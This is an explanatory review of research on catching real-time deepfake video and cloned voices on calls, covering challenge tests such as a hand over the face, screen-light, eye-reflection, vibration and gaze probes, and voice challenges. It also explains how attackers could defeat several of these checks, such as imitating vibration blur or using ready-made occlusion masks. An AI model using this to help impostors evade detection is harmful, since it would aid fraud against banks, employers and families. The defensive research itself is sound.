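For the human test, Mittal and colleagues chose 150 clips of about 10 seconds each. The clips covered one challenge from each class, plus a set with no challenge, and included genuine, FSGAN and DeepFaceLab versions. The researchers picked pairs of people who matched in sex, complexion and face shape. They left out LIA because it failed most challenges so plainly.

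The judges first saw examples of typical flaws and took a quiz, which 43 of 60 recruits passed. Each then watched 45 clips and recorded whether the person had performed the action, how real the video looked, and which flaws were visible and where. The score for one viewing was:

degradation = max(1 − *C*, 1 − *R*)

*C* is 1 if the judge saw the action and 0 if not, and *R* is realism from 0 to 1. A clip that showed the hand and was rated 0.7 for realism scored 0.3. A clip with a perfect face and no hand scored 1, the worst possible result.

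These scores separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. With a cut-off of 0.37, the judges were right 81.2% of the time. For occlusion and deformation, the judges marked a vanishing object in about 47% of the fakes.

The AUC appears to pool all the clips, including those with no challenge, so it does not show how much the challenges helped. The average degradation scores show this better. Adding a challenge raised degradation by 25% for DeepFaceLab but only 6% for FSGAN, whose fakes already had visible flaws in the skin. It also raised degradation by 12% for the genuine videos, since an odd gesture makes an honest caller look less convincing too. The judges also had the advantage of being recently trained and knowing that they were looking for fakes.

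### Scoring by software

Mittal and colleagues first tried two published deepfake detectors, which did little better than guessing (AUCs of 0.500 and 0.537), probably because their training videos contained nothing like a hand sweeping across a face. The team then built its own system, which separately measured picture quality and whether the action appeared.

To measure quality, a neural network turned each video into a list of 512 numbers. Training pulled the lists for genuine videos together and pushed those for fakes away. The quality score *f* was the similarity between a video's list and the average list for genuine videos. The loss of quality was then:

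loss = (*f*(genuine) − *f*(fake)) / *f*(genuine)

The genuine video here showed the victim performing the same challenge. If it scored 0.90 and the fake scored 0.72, the loss was 20%.

A different program checked for each action. For the hand, it measured the visible area of the face, which should shrink when the hand covers the face and grow again afterwards. If the face-swap software had painted a face over the hand, the area barely changed and the video failed. The combined score was 100% if the action was missing, and otherwise equalled the loss of quality.

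This system reached an AUC of 0.801. In an earlier version of the paper, Mittal and colleagues scored only picture quality and got 0.732, so checking for the action probably accounts for much of the improvement.

A real service would find the 0.801 result hard to reproduce. The quality measure and several of the action checks compared each fake with a genuine video of the victim doing the same thing, which an employer or bank would not normally have. Some of the people in the results also appeared in the training videos.

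### Which challenges did best

The table gives the software's results. The middle columns are for FSGAN, and the last column is the average for the three programs.

| Challenge | FSGAN fakes that showed the action | Loss of picture quality in FSGAN fakes | Combined score, three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Head movement | 98.1% | 16.8% | 26.5% |
| Flashing light | 83.3% | 17.7% | 49.1% |
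| Changing expression | 35.8% | 13.9% | 61.3% |
| Sunglasses | 7.2% | 10.3% | 67.7% |
| Protruding tongue | 19.9% | 16.1% | 82.0% |
| Face mask | 21.7% | 18.4% | 82.6% |
| Finger pressed into the face | 19.8% | 23.9% | 82.7% |
| Hand over the face | 6.2% | 12.6% | 91.4% |

Putting a hand over the face did best by a clear margin, almost entirely because of fakes in which the detection software could not find the expected covering and uncovering of the face. The hand did little extra damage to the picture. FSGAN's loss of quality was 12.6% with the hand and 12.1% when the person sat still, while DeepFaceLab's was 12.4% and 10.3%. A recipient who watched only for smears and glitches might have accepted a fake that had removed the hand. Across all the challenges, Mittal and colleagues estimated that missing actions contributed about three times as much to the scores as poor picture quality.

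Head movement did worst for the opposite reason. FSGAN reproduced the movement almost every time, and the picture degraded only modestly, though more than with the hand. This does not contradict Anderson's tip, because participants turned their heads only as far as was comfortable, and the software counted the movement as done if the head went more than 10 degrees in each of four directions. DeepFaceLab was also trained on footage from a camera that moved around each person, an advantage a fraudster might lack.

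A side experiment supports Anderson's point about missing photos. The researchers filmed one person looking left, right, up and down, and trained a separate DeepFaceLab model on each direction. Each model worked well only near its training direction, while a fifth model, trained on all four, worked across the whole range. The turns went to about 40 degrees, so the experiment does not show whether more photos would have been enough for a full profile.

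The ranking of head movement and lighting is less certain. The paper's summary ranks head movement above lighting for both people and software, but lighting ranks higher in the software scores. Changes in lighting also led the human judges to mistake some genuine videos for fakes.

### Which challenges people would accept

Mittal and colleagues asked 25 participants how willing they would be to do each task in an online meeting to prove who they were. Participants were most willing to move their heads, followed by the tasks using a hand, sunglasses and a face mask. They were less willing to change expression or press a finger into their face, and least willing to stick out their tongue or shine a flashing light at themselves.

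The hand challenge was therefore a good compromise in 2022, because it was the most effective in the software test, needed no equipment and was less awkward than most of the others. Sunglasses and masks are harmless enough, but the caller has to have them within reach. The tongue challenge scored far better than head movement, but it would be a strange thing to ask of a client. The researchers suggested that people might object less if software made the assessment and then deleted the video.

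### A fake prepared for the test

The DeepFaceLab and FSGAN fakes in the main experiment came from an attacker who had made no special preparations. Mittal and colleagues attributed much of the fakes' trouble with hands and masks to the lack of a segmentation step, which separates the face from objects in front of it. DeepFaceLab could include this step, so the researchers also built a stronger version that used it.

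They trained it on more varied pictures of the victim and added a segmentation network specific to that person. The work took about three weeks. The resulting fakes withstood many of the challenges, especially occlusion, which had exposed the ordinary versions most reliably. The researchers noted that this required abundant footage, which usually exists only for celebrities. It would also be available if the person being impersonated were cooperating, such as a job applicant who pays someone else to sit the interview.

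They responded by asking for several challenges in a row. They showed judges four challenges for each of ten identities, presenting each new clip with the earlier ones. Degradation rose with every challenge, and both the human and software scores approached 90% by the fourth. The whole sequence took less than a minute. This fits Mirsky's argument that an attacker has to prepare for everything, provided that the challenges come from different classes.

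The results for the sequence, however, cover only fakes. A single challenge had already made genuine videos look worse, and each further request could make an honest caller seem suspicious or lose patience. The researchers compared the fakes with the old cut-off of 37%, which doesn't show how many genuine callers would have crossed it after four challenges.

The stronger DeepFaceLab was also a counterexample to the hand test, published in the same paper as the test's best results. Victims were protected mainly because a fraudster had to find footage of each new identity and train the model for weeks. That protection depended on nobody releasing a ready-made occlusion mask that worked on any face, and by 2026 Firc and colleagues were testing against such a mask.

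## 2022 to 2026: testing a caller with light, shadows, gaze and vibration

Asking a caller to show a hand or turn sideways depends on their cooperation. In another group of tests, which researchers call active probing, the caller can sit still while software changes something around them, such as the colour of their screen, and checks the video for the physical effect. These tests usually need software at both ends of the call because most of the effects are too faint to judge by eye.

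### Light from the screen

A video caller's screen lights their face, and the other side of the call partly controls what that screen shows. If the screen turns from dark to bright, the light on the caller's face should change too. *Face Flashing* (2018) describes an early liveness check based on this effect. A server uses a random seed to choose a series of pictures, the screen flashes them in turn, and software examines the light reflected from the face.

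In 2020, Shang and Wu adapted the idea in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment* so that it would not interrupt the conversation. Suppose Alice wants to check Bob. Her software changes the spot her camera uses to set its exposure, which makes her video brighter or darker. Bob's screen shows that video and casts the changing light on his face. Ten times a second, Alice's software measures the brightness of a small square on the bridge of Bob's nose, a place that people rarely cover and that moves little when they talk. It filters out the faster changes, which are mostly noise, and compares the rest with the changes in Alice's video.

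The system accepted at least 92.5% of genuine users and rejected 94.4% of fakes on average. The fakes used face reenactment, which transfers an attacker's expressions to existing footage of the victim, so their lighting came from the old footage. A face swap is a harder case because the attacker is sitting in front of the screen, and the swap may carry over some of the screen's light.

Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, also used the display to change the face's appearance in a controlled way and measured any departure from the expected change. Their method varies the hue. Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, explain that webcams' automatic exposure adjustment can hide a change in brightness but not one in hue.

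Room light weakens both versions. When Shang and Wu switched a 27-inch monitor from black to white, the brightness value on a volunteer's nose rose from about 105 to 132. If these values are treated as proportional to the light, the screen added 27 units to the room's 105, or 26%. If the room light were four times as strong, the same 27 units would add only 6%.

Choi and colleagues tried a less intrusive test that uses whatever is already on the shared screen, such as slides. They trained a separate network for each of four people on about 30 minutes of webcam footage of that person watching videos. The network estimates the screen's colours from the face and checks them against what the person should be watching. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "genuine".

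The researchers simulated deepfakes in that test, rather than using real ones, by including periods when the person watched something other than the expected slides. An honest caller reading email would therefore also count as suspicious. Accuracy was about 71% when people kept fairly still, in both dim and lit rooms, but fell to 62% when they moved their heads a lot in a lit room. The method did not work at all with a bright lamp close to the face.

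A privacy study from April 2026 shows that the light on a face can remain detectable over an ordinary video call. In *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 students in 13 rooms over Zoom, Teams, Skype and WeChat, and used the light on their faces to work out which of 28 computer programs each had open. Within each category of program, their network identified 84% to 92% of single frames correctly, and combining neighbouring frames raised the overall accuracy to 99.3%. Everyone in the study was genuine, so it does not show that the light can expose a deepfake. It does suggest that compression interferes with such a check less than a strong lamp does, and that a company checking its callers this way could also tell what they were doing on their computers.

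### A pattern in the eye

Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, proposed showing a simple shape on the shared screen and looking for its reflection on the front of the caller's eyes, which act as small curved mirrors. Their software finds the face and eyes, cuts out each iris and converts it to pure black and white. It then slides copies of the shape, in several sizes, across the iris. At each position it scores how well the light and dark areas match, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. If even the best score is low, that suggests a fake.

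Guo and colleagues recorded two people on Zoom, about 30 centimetres from the screen, and made fakes with DeepFaceLive and the portrait animator Avatarify. The shapes showed up clearly in the real eyes, while the fakes had a correlation of nearly zero. The researchers did not report an error rate, and two people are too few to estimate one. High-contrast shapes worked best, and colours hardly came through, possibly because of compression. A desk lamp of up to 460 lumens made little difference.

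The main obstacle is size. Guo and colleagues estimated the height of the reflection in the eye as

*z = hr/d*

where *h* is the height of the shape on the screen, *r* the radius of the eyeball and *d* the distance to the screen. A shape 14.5 centimetres high, seen from 30 centimetres by an eye with a radius of 1.25 centimetres, gives a reflection 0.6 centimetres high. The number of pixels it covers from top to bottom is

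*n = zfM / (w(d − f))*

where *f* is the camera's focal length (0.5 centimetres), *w* the height of its sensor (0.45 centimetres) and *M* the number of rows of pixels (720). The result is about 16, so the reflection covers a square of roughly 16 × 16 = 256 pixels.

This is probably too generous. A convex mirror forms an image of height *hR/2d*, where *R* is the radius of its curve, and the front of the eye curves more tightly than the eyeball as a whole, with a radius of about 0.78 centimetres. That reduces the reflection to 0.19 centimetres. Distance and video quality reduce it further:

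| Distance and video height | Pixels from top to bottom, Guo and colleagues' formula | Pixels from top to bottom, mirror formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, 720 rows | 16 | 5 |
| 60 cm, 720 rows | 4 | 1.3 |
| 60 cm, 360 rows | 2 | 0.6 |

The lower rows are closer to a normal call. Firc and colleagues seated their volunteers 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera, and when Huang and colleagues sampled a 25-minute Zoom stream, more than 40% of the frames were only 360 pixels high. At that distance and resolution, a triangle and a diamond look the same, and the software could at best detect a bright spot in the eye. The caller would have to lean in close, so the test would again depend on a request that an impostor can refuse.

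### A vibrating phone

*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes SFake, a system for smartphone calls that makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs in the same rhythm. The movement is only about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, but it disturbs the camera's focus enough to soften sharp edges slightly. A face-swap program draws a new face for each frame and does not reproduce such a slight blur, so the sharpness of the fake face does not follow the vibration.

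The calling app focuses on the face and zooms in to about twice the normal size. It then starts the vibration motor in a chosen pattern, such as half a second on and half a second off. For four seconds it measures the sharpness of a few small areas around the nose, mouth and jaw, leaving out the eyes and eyebrows because they move too much. It keeps only the rhythms in sharpness that the pattern should produce and passes the result, one number per frame, to a small neural network.

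Xie and Luo filmed 15 people with eight phone models and made fakes with five face-swap programs. SFake classified 95.2% to 98.8% of the clips correctly, depending on the program, and did best on DeepFaceLive, which had produced the fakes it was trained on. These figures may be too high, because the researchers cut ten overlapping four-second clips from each 20-second recording and picked the training clips at random. Some test clips may therefore have shown nearly the same footage as training clips.

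The phone was also on a stand, 20 centimetres from the face. When someone held it in their hand, accuracy fell to 58%. Xie and Luo raised this to 92% by making the measured areas follow the outline of the face. The other conditions are harder to meet:

- Accuracy dropped sharply when the video was smaller than 1920 × 1080 pixels, and none of the Zoom frames that Huang and colleagues sampled was that large.
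- The method worked from about 20 to 60 centimetres, and in light as weak as a computer screen in a dark room, but not in dimmer light.
- Too little zoom made the blur too faint to measure. With too much, the blur became strong enough for DeepFaceLive and one other program to copy, and accuracy fell to about 83%.

Xie and Luo suggest analysing the video on the caller's phone before sending it, so that a poor connection doesn't affect the check. But an impostor controls that phone. Shang and Wu, discussing an earlier check that relied on motion sensors, point out that an attacker can feed such a system false data or send back a false result.

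### Where the caller looks

The gaze test relies on the other person's face, which is already on the caller's screen, so it sends no signal of its own. People usually look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, tested whether a deepfake disturbs this pattern.

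Their software estimates the direction of the caller's gaze from the video and calculates where it meets the screen. It measures the distance from this point to six places on the partner's face, such as the eyes and nose, and records who is speaking. A neural network then classifies about a minute of these measurements at a time.

The team recorded 47 volunteers in natural conversations of about 11 minutes and made two fakes of each, one with DeepFaceLive and one with FaceShifter, which needs only one photo of the victim. The network was right 82% of the time overall. If real recordings and the two kinds of fake were equally common in the test, always answering "fake" would have been right about 67% of the time. In separate tests, the network reached 99% against FaceShifter but only 73% against DeepFaceLive. FaceShifter often left the eyes looking lifeless when the person controlling the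 fake turned away from the camera, while DeepFaceLive copied that person's gaze better.

The test mostly detected how poorly the fake copied the driver's eyes, and the better deepfake program had already removed much of that flaw. The remaining difference between real and fake is small compared with the error in the gaze estimates, which missed the true point on the screen by about 4 centimetres on average. Kohler and colleagues tried another gaze program that first adjusts to each user, but the adjustment also removed the differences between real and fake.

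Glasses alone caused no trouble, but even the slightest glare on them made the estimates wildly wrong. The team used extra lights to prevent glare. They thought this would probably be impossible outside a controlled setting. They also warned that the system could mistake people for deepfakes if they have a squint or social differences that affect eye contact. A bank could hardly use a test with that flaw on customers who do not know they are being tested.

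### Shadows and a hand past the lamp

Popular advice applies the same physics without software. It suggests checking whether the shadows on the face match the room, or asking the caller to wave a hand between a lamp and their face to cast a moving shadow. The second idea is sound for a face swap because only part of the head is synthetic. A shadow that crosses the real neck and forehead should continue across the generated cheeks without a jump in position, colour or timing.

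None of the experiments above tested either tip. The flashing light in *GOTCHA*, a similar challenge, was one of the weaker ones. A moving shadow has a sharper edge than a flash and might be harder to copy, but this is an untested guess.

The moving shadow is the better of the two tips. A still shadow is hard to interpret when the viewer cannot see where the lamps are, and a room with two lamps and a window can produce odd shadows on a real face. When the caller casts a shadow by moving a hand, the viewer at least knows when it should appear. The hand can also stay to one side of the face, so an occlusion mask would not help the fake. A shadow that breaks at the edge of the face is a good reason to stop the call, but one that crosses smoothly proves little, because the driver's face is under the same lamp and a good swap follows the driver's lighting.

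### Whether a random signal lasts longer

Deepfake developers can study a fixed tell, such as missing blinks, and remove it from all future calls, but a random signal is different on every call. Xie and Luo argue that this forces the attacker, rather than the defender, to keep up. Shang and Wu add that a forger would have to calculate the reflected light for every frame from the positions of the head, camera and screen, which would slow the fake down.

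However, the caller's device must receive the signal in order to display the colours or run the motor, so an attacker's software could read it too and alter the fake to match. This looks easy for vibration. Xie and Luo imitated the effect with a standard blur filter to study it, and a forger could apply a similar filter to the fake face in time with the motor. Randomising the signal would then stop only forgers whose software reacts too slowly.

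These tests also allow less randomness than they seem to. SFake can vary the length of each vibration cycle, but it uses only three settings for the share of the cycle in which the motor runs, because finer differences did not show up reliably in the blur. Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the simple shapes reflected in the eye with text, such as the date and time of the meeting. Text would need far more pixels than a reflection normally covers, and an attacker would also know the date and time.

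A generator that models lighting would be a more serious problem for the screen tests, because it could pass without detecting the signal. The coloured light falls on the driver's real face, and a swap that preserves lighting copies it, much as earlier swaps copied the driver's pulse. StreamingSwap already preserves lighting somewhat better than InSwapper. Portrait animators that work from one photo should remain easier to catch, since their lighting comes from the photo, but a developer could add a relighting step.

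Choi and colleagues tested that step on one person in 2024, using two existing programs that change the light on a face. In a dim room with little movement, the programs cut the accuracy of the screen-light test by roughly 15%. In a brighter room with large head movements, they made little difference because they relit the face inaccurately. A screen test might therefore last longer if the caller also had to move, although movement made the test less accurate for genuine callers too.

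The published accuracies for these probes were measured on fakes made with tools available between 2020 and 2025. The live sessions that Firc and colleagues reported in October 2026 tested only gestures. A bank that wanted to use screen light or vibration would first have to run its own trial with current face swaps, ordinary webcams and callers sitting at their usual distance.

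## 2022 to 2026: voices, unusual sounds and delay

On an ordinary phone call, a fraudster needs only a fake voice. For a demonstration in 2022, Mirsky cloned a chief executive's voice from three seconds of audio. To expose such a voice, Mirsky suggested asking the caller to whistle, put on an unusual accent, or hum or sing a tune chosen at random. Kahn published these requests alongside the gestures for video calls. By February 2024, researchers had tried whistling, accents and singing on a newer voice converter, and all three did poorly at exposing it.

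### Why a voice model struggles with a whistle

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023), which Mirsky co-wrote, gives reasons to expect these requests to work. A voice converter is trained on recordings of people talking. Speech lies mostly at lower frequencies, and its mix of frequencies keeps a fairly consistent shape, so developers give the model a compressed description of the sound that keeps what matters for speech. A whistle is close to a single pure tone and contains no words. The compressed description may lose much of it, and the model has not been trained to produce one.

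Yasur and colleagues argued that a model trained to handle more kinds of sound would have to be larger, and so harder to run live. Training already has to balance making the voice realistic with making it resemble the victim, and every further aim competes with those. If the caller talks over music, the software has to separate the voice, convert it and mix the music back in, which the researchers called an open problem. The best tools also needed 20 to 30 minutes of the victim's voice, and few people have published that much audio of themselves humming.

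It is hard to tell who is whistling from the sound alone, so a fraudster can switch the voice converter off, whistle, and switch it on again. For this reason, Yasur and colleagues rated whistling as a weak test against a skilled attacker. They rated accents as only moderately hard to fake, and humming and singing as strong tests.

### Four checks on one answer

Their system, D-CAPTCHA, asks callers to state their name, plays a randomly chosen instruction and records what follows a tone. It then makes four checks:

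- realism: a deepfake detector looks for distortion in the answer
- identity: a speaker-recognition model compares the answer with the voice that stated the name
- task: a classifier looks for the requested sound
- time: the answer must begin within about a second of the tone

The identity check is there to catch a caller who switches the converter off. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the software calculates

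*d* = ‖*f*(name) − *f*(answer)‖²

where *f* stands for the network. A large *d* suggests two different voices. This cannot show that the first voice was genuine, so the recipient also hears the recorded name and decides whether to accept the call. The time limit stops the caller from switching to slower software that processes a whole recording at once. A caller must pass all four checks.

To choose a voice tool, the team reviewed 25 papers on fast voice conversion and took the four recent systems with public code: AdaIN-VC, MediumVC, FragmentVC and StarGANv2-VC. They added ASSEM-VC, which is not a live system, for comparison. Forty-one volunteers rated 90 short clips, 60 of them fake, from 1 (fake) to 5 (real). The researchers counted a volunteer as fooled if a fake scored above that person's average for real clips minus one standard deviation. StarGANv2-VC did best, fooling volunteers 46%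 of the time. The paper's summary states most volunteers could not tell real from fake, a stronger claim than this result supports. But the volunteers knew some clips were fake, and a victim under pressure would probably notice less.

The detection experiment used only StarGANv2-VC and did not test the time check. Twenty people recorded ordinary speech and nine tasks, including singing, humming, coughing, clapping and imitating an accent. The researchers set each automatic check to reject about 1% of genuine answers. The complete system was then right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. The best detector for ordinary speech was right 71% of the time and missed about a third of the fakes.

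Much of the improvement probably came from checking the task and the speaker's identity, because the challenges did not consistently make the fakes sound worse. The strongest realism detector had an AUC of 0.949 on ordinary speech. With challenges, its AUC was as high as 0.978 but fell to 0.928 for singing and 0.833 for coughing. The identity check was weak on humming and coughing, which carry little of a person's voice. A fraudster might therefore pass the check by humming in their own voice, although the team had rated humming as a strong challenge.

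Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later found in *D-CAPTCHA++* that deliberately altered audio sometimes got past a rebuilt version of the automatic checks, and that retraining the checks removed most of this weakness.

### The same requests against a newer converter

Govind Mittal, who had led the *GOTCHA* study of video challenges, also led a much larger test, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024). One hundred people, half on smartphones and half on computers, recorded ordinary speech and up to 20 challenges, mostly while reading single sentences. The team then made 1.6 million fakes with FreeVC, a free program that can convert any voice into any other from a short sample.

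Their software scored each recording as follows:

degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *Q*/5)]

*C* is 1 if the software detected the requested action and 0 if not. *W* is the share of word information lost between the script and an automatic transcript, and *Q* is the predicted sound quality on a five-point scale. Suppose a fake loses a fifth of the word information and has a quality of 4. If it keeps the requested whisper, it scores (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.13. If the whisper comes out as normal speech, the score is 0.47.

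The table shows how well this score separated real from fake in the full collection. The last column gives the accuracy of human listeners, who heard a smaller set of high-quality clips. The team reported their accuracy separately for each of the ten best challenges and for ordinary speech.

| Request | Software, AUC | Listeners, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary speech) | 0.56 | 52.2% |
| Clap | 0.51 | – |
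| Cough or whistle | 0.54 | – |
| Imitate an accent | 0.57 | – |
| Sing | 0.70 | – |
| Speak with emotion | 0.82 | 68.3% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 0.86 | 84.5% |
| Whisper | 0.92 | 69.6% |
| Say foreign words | 0.97 | 58.5% |
| Speak with a cupped mouth | 0.97 | 84.9% |
| Talk over instrumental music | 0.98 | 89.2% |

In tests by Mittal and colleagues, detection using whistling or accents, two of the requests in Kahn's article, was close to guessing. Singing worked better but narrowly missed the team's cutoff. They did not test humming separately. They also reported that six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks were ineffective against FreeVC, 13 months after the D-CAPTCHA paper appeared.

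The newer converter may be only part of the explanation, because the scoring had also changed. *PITCH* does not check whether the converted voice matches the victim's, since the team did not want to rely on a sample of the victim's voice. Its score would therefore not show whether a fraudster singing through FreeVC still sounded like themselves. The result shows that the singing often survived conversion, but not that it sounded like the victim.

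Requests to cough or whistle failed because genuine recordings scored almost as badly as fakes, and because these sounds contain no words that the software could vary at random. Requests to clap failed against FreeVC, which turned claps into bursts of noise that the checking software accepted as claps.

The best requests worked mainly because FreeVC removed the sounds the caller was supposed to add. Detection software picked up the muffled sound of a cupped mouth 87 percentage points less often in fakes than in genuine recordings, and instrumental music 96 points less often. Predicted sound quality was only 11 points lower in the cupped-mouth fakes, compared with 8 points lower for ordinary speech. As with the hand test on video, a recipient who checks only for distortion may accept a clear voice that should be muffled.

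Music has a drawback because a genuine caller's phone may also filter out background sound. Cupping the mouth needs no second device. Participants were generally willing to do all ten challenges that the team kept, which typically took about six seconds each.

### What listeners gained from software

For the human test, Mittal and colleagues picked fakes that closely matched the victim's voice and had high predicted quality, and balanced them with genuine clips. Sixty-three people judged the clips, with each clip decided by a majority vote of three. Their average accuracy was 72.6%, including ordinary speech, on which they were close to chance. For the ten challenges alone, the average works out at 74.6%.

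A new group of 91 people judged each clip, saw the software's verdict and could then change their answer. The researchers told them the software was right 87.7% of the time. The listeners' accuracy rose to 79.4%. They switched answers 45% of the time when they were wrong and the software was right, and 30% of the time when they were right and the software was wrong. Adding a short explanation made no noticeable difference.

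The team's headline figure of 84.5% comes from a further step, in which the software overruled people whenever its adjusted confidence was higher than theirs. This left people with 56% of the decisions. The combination was still less accurate than the software alone. The case for keeping people involved is that a wrongly rejected call is hard to get back, as Mittal and colleagues point out.

When the software could overrule people, accuracy on ordinary speech was 88.4%, higher than for most of the challenges, even though the software had barely beaten guessing on ordinary speech in the full collection. The selection of clips may have made real and fake easier for it to separate, so the 84.5% may not carry over to real calls. The study also used recorded clips and did not include commercial voice tools such as ElevenLabs.

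### Singing, laughter and coughs since 2025

Newer models weaken the argument that a fraudster would need recordings of the victim humming. In *OneVoice*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 100,000 hours of speech and about 400 hours of singing by other people. The model needs only a short sample of the target's voice. In tests on 400 pairs of recordings, the pitch of the converted singing closely followed the original, with a correlation of 0.898.

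Wang and colleagues also noticed that OneVoice converted laughter and coughs, although they did not measure how well. This surprised them because OneVoice works from features designed for speech recognition, and researchers had commonly assumed that such features discard sounds without words. OneVoice cannot yet do any of this on a call because it does not process sound as a stream, but Wang and colleagues plan to add streaming.

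Singing is also still difficult for voice converters. *YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing converters that work from a short sample as fragile on real songs, partly because backing harmonies interfere and the software makes errors in detecting the pitch. Backing harmonies would not be a problem if a caller sang alone into a phone.

Text-to-speech programs can now produce many of these sounds on request. *NVV-SuperBench* (2026) lists laughter, humming and coughing among the options in one program, Higgs-Audio. *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs had to insert 16 kinds of sound into speech, including laughs, coughs, yawns and hums. The leading entry scored about 75 out of 100 on an automatic measure of whether each sound was present, in the right place and natural. These programs speak from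 a script, so a fraudster would have to type the request or have other software write it.

The evidence is thinner for live conversion. Li and colleagues tested Zero-VC, the system without look-ahead, on ordinary speech. The pitch of its output had a correlation of 0.688 with the speaker's, so a hummed tune might well come out wrong, but they did not test this. Asking a caller to hum a tune could still expose some fakes today, but a convincing tune is poor evidence that the caller is genuine.

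### Delay compared with the network

Yasur and colleagues counted a voice converter as live if it added no more than a second of delay, reasoning that a longer wait might make a victim suspicious. Current systems add far less. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total delay of 77.1 milliseconds, and *RT-VC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

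Phone networks add delays of a similar size. The International Telecommunication Union's planning guidance, G.114, treats delays of up to 150 milliseconds in one direction as acceptable for most calls and 400 milliseconds as the upper limit. Part of the delay comes from distance, since a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

Suppose the network takes 100 milliseconds each way and the caller starts to answer 300 milliseconds after hearing a question. The recipient hears a silence of 100 + 300 + 100 = 500 milliseconds. A voice converter lengthens only the caller's side:

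| Caller | Added by conversion, ms | Silence the recipient hears, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | 500 |
| Zero-VC | about 21 | about 521 |
| RT-VC | 61 | 561 |
| SynthVC | 77 | 577 |
| MeanVC | 212 | 712 |
| X-VC | 298 | 798 |
| Genuine, with 200 ms each way | 0 | 700 |

The Zero-VC figure includes an estimate of the computing time. Audio drivers and the software that feeds the converted voice into the call would add some delay to every converter's total. Even so, a genuine caller on a slow connection is delayed about as much as a fraudster using *MeanVC* on a good one. The caller's thinking time can easily vary by more than the delay any of these systems adds.

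Delay is therefore a poor sign that a live voice is fake, whereas face swaps added about a second to the video challenges that Firc and colleagues ran. A time limit such as D-CAPTCHA's is still useful against a caller who needs several seconds to prepare an answer with slower software, but it would not stop any of the converters in the table.

### Cloned voices and telephone sound

Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested listeners on voice clones that commercial tools make from a few seconds of audio. Listeners judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated, and whether two recordings came from the same person. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), they recognised an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time and took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. The second figure matters more on a call from a supposed relative or boss, because the recipient is usually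 judging whether the voice is familiar, not whether it is synthetic. The 60% figure covers only the fakes, so its usefulness depends on how often the same listeners called a real voice artificial.

A traditional phone line makes the judgement harder. Yasur and colleagues imitated one in their listening test by keeping only the frequencies from 300 to 3,000 hertz. People can still follow the words, but the filter removes much of the hiss in sounds such as "s" and "f", along with any flaws the converter left in it. The lower limit removes the basic pitch of most adult voices. Listeners can infer the pitch from the higher frequencies, but they have less detail for comparing the voice with the one they remember.

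People are also used to bad sound on the phone. Mittal and colleagues suggest that, after years of dropouts, noise and narrow bandwidth, listeners have learned to make sense of whatever they hear. A metallic edge in a fake voice that would stand out in a studio recording can pass for a weak signal, and a fraudster can encourage that mistake by complaining about the connection.

Detection software also loses information. The recordings in *PITCH* kept frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so a 3,000-hertz limit would remove more than half the range. Yasur and colleagues warn that compression and added noise, both common on calls, can erase the faint patterns some detectors rely on, without any effort by the attacker. Internet calls usually carry a wider range of frequencies than old phone lines, but they still compress the sound.

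It is uncertain how a phone line would affect the better voice challenges. Cupping the mouth mainly dulls the higher frequencies, which a phone line already cuts, so a genuine caller's muffling may be harder to hear. A whisper is quiet and breathy, and noise on a poor connection could make it inaudible. Mittal and colleagues recorded half their participants on smartphones, but through a website rather than over a phone call. A bank would need to repeat the test on its own lines before rejecting a customer whose whisper did not come through.

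## 2024 to 2026: the hand test meets tools that can handle hands

In the *GOTCHA* tests, a hand over the face exposed deepfakes better than any other challenge, mainly because ordinary face-swap software painted the new face over the hand. By 2024, free programs had occlusion masks that leave the hand visible. In tests published in 2026, covering the face no longer helped to expose a swap made with such a mask, although spread fingers could still distort the swap.

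### How the mask reached ordinary users

An occlusion mask comes from a small neural network that labels each pixel in the face area as face or obstacle. The program then mixes two pictures:

output = *m* × new face + (1 − *m*) × original frame

The viewer sees the synthetic face where *m* is 1, on the uncovered parts of the face, and the driver's real hand where *m* is 0. Programs usually soften the border to hide the join, so *m* is between 0 and 1 at the edge of the hand. For example, a pixel where *m* is 0.5 is an equal mix of real finger and synthetic cheek.

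This probably explains why the shape of the hand matters. Three spread fingers have six long edges with strips of face between them, while a flat hand has one outline. With spread fingers, far more of the picture lies near a border, where a small error in the mask can erase a finger or expose the driver's own skin.

Petrov and colleagues added such a mask, XSeg, to DeepFaceLab in about 2020, two years before Kahn and Mirsky published the hand test. It took effort to use well then, as the *GOTCHA* team found when they spent three weeks preparing their stronger fakes.

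Ready-made masks made that work unnecessary. A version of *roop unleashed*, a free face-swap program, released on 22 April 2024 could use XSeg for "partial face occlusion". Its developers had to rewrite much of the swapping code to add it. FaceFusion also had a mask by December 2024, when version 3.1.0 made it adjustable. The same release could load models made for DeepFaceLive and let users choose a webcam.

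About 20 months therefore passed between Mirsky's paper and the first of these two releases.

### The three-finger video

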